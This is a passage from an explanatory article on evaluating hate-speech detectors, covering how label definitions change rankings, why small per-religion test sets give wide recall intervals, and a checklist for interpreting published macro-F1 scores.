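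| F1 if only comments against Muslims count | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| F1 if criticism of Islam also counts | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Which detector scores clearly higher depends on the definition used. Neither score is wrong, but a platform that protects criticism of religion would make a serious mistake by choosing the eager detector for its score of 0.85.

Two detectors with similar scores can also make different kinds of errors. On the Arabic comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80, and the better fine-tuned model had 0.77. False alarms made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors but only 42% to 58% of the fine-tuned models' errors. The researchers examined 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly flagged, and 35 of them were religious advice or rules about modesty. All three annotators had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. A platform using that model would tend to remove ordinary religious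 advice, and the macro-F1 score would not show this.

### Small numbers of posts about one religion

The English tweets in Ramponi and colleagues' corpus include 663 cases of religious hate, but only 179 are against Jews. The researchers tested their detectors on a fifth of the corpus at a time, so each test set has about 36 of those 179 cases.

If a detector finds a share *p* of *n* hateful posts, a rough 95% interval for its recall is

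$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 36, the interval runs from about 49% to 81%. The same result could come from a detector that misses half of the anti-Jewish tweets or one that misses a fifth.

| Target | Tweets in the corpus | Tweets in one test set | Margin at 65% recall, one test set | Margin at 65% recall, all five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jews | 179 | about 36 | ±16 points | ±7 points |
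| Christians | 219 | about 44 | ±14 points | ±6 points |
| Muslims | 265 | about 53 | ±13 points | ±6 points |

Suppose the detector found 65% of the anti-Jewish tweets and 80% of the anti-Muslim ones in a single test set. The margin of error on that 15-point difference would be about 19 points, so the detector might be equally good at both. Combining the five test sets would reduce the margin to about 8 points, and a 15-point difference would then be fairly clear. Researchers who use this kind of rotating test should pool the results before comparing religions.

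Reducing the margin of error for anti-Jewish tweets to 5 points would take about 350 such tweets. At the rate in this corpus, a team would have to label nearly 14,000 tweets to find that many. A separate test set of posts about Jews would require less labeling, but it would still need plenty of harmless posts to measure false alarms, which recall doesn't count.

These intervals account only for chance in which posts ended up in the test set, and they assume that the labels are correct. Suppose a detector finds 23 of 36 anti-Jewish tweets, a recall of 64%. If the annotators had voted that five of the tweets it missed were not hateful, the recall would be 23 out of 31, or 74%.

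### A checklist for published scores

The checklist below uses as its example the best English result from Ramponi and colleagues, a macro-F1 of 64.94 out of 100. They don't report precision, recall or F1 for religious hate, but these can be approximated from their averages across both classes and the overall accuracy.

| Question | Why it matters | The score of 64.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Does an attack on a religion count, or only an attack on its followers? | The answer can reverse the ranking of detectors. | Both count if the negativity is indiscriminate. |
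| Did the team drop disputed posts? | Dropping them makes the test easier. | Yes. It kept 7,028 of 8,000 tweets, after removing those without a majority and those with contested earlier labels. |
| Are the individual votes available? | Without them, nobody can calculate a ceiling or score disputed posts separately. | Yes. |
| What would a trivial detector score? | A score means little without a baseline. | 47.52, for never flagging anything. |
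| What is the F1 for the hateful class alone? | A macro-F1 also rewards correct answers on harmless posts, which are usually easier. | About 41. |
| Are most errors misses or false alarms? | They harm different people. | False alarms. Recall is about 68%, but precision is only about 29%. |
| Is the lead over the next detector larger than the uncertainty? | A small lead may be luck. | No. The runner-up scored 64.93. |
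| How many hateful posts are there for each religion, and does each have its own score? | An average can hide poor results for one group. | There are 179 to 265 for each religion, but the score covers all three together. |
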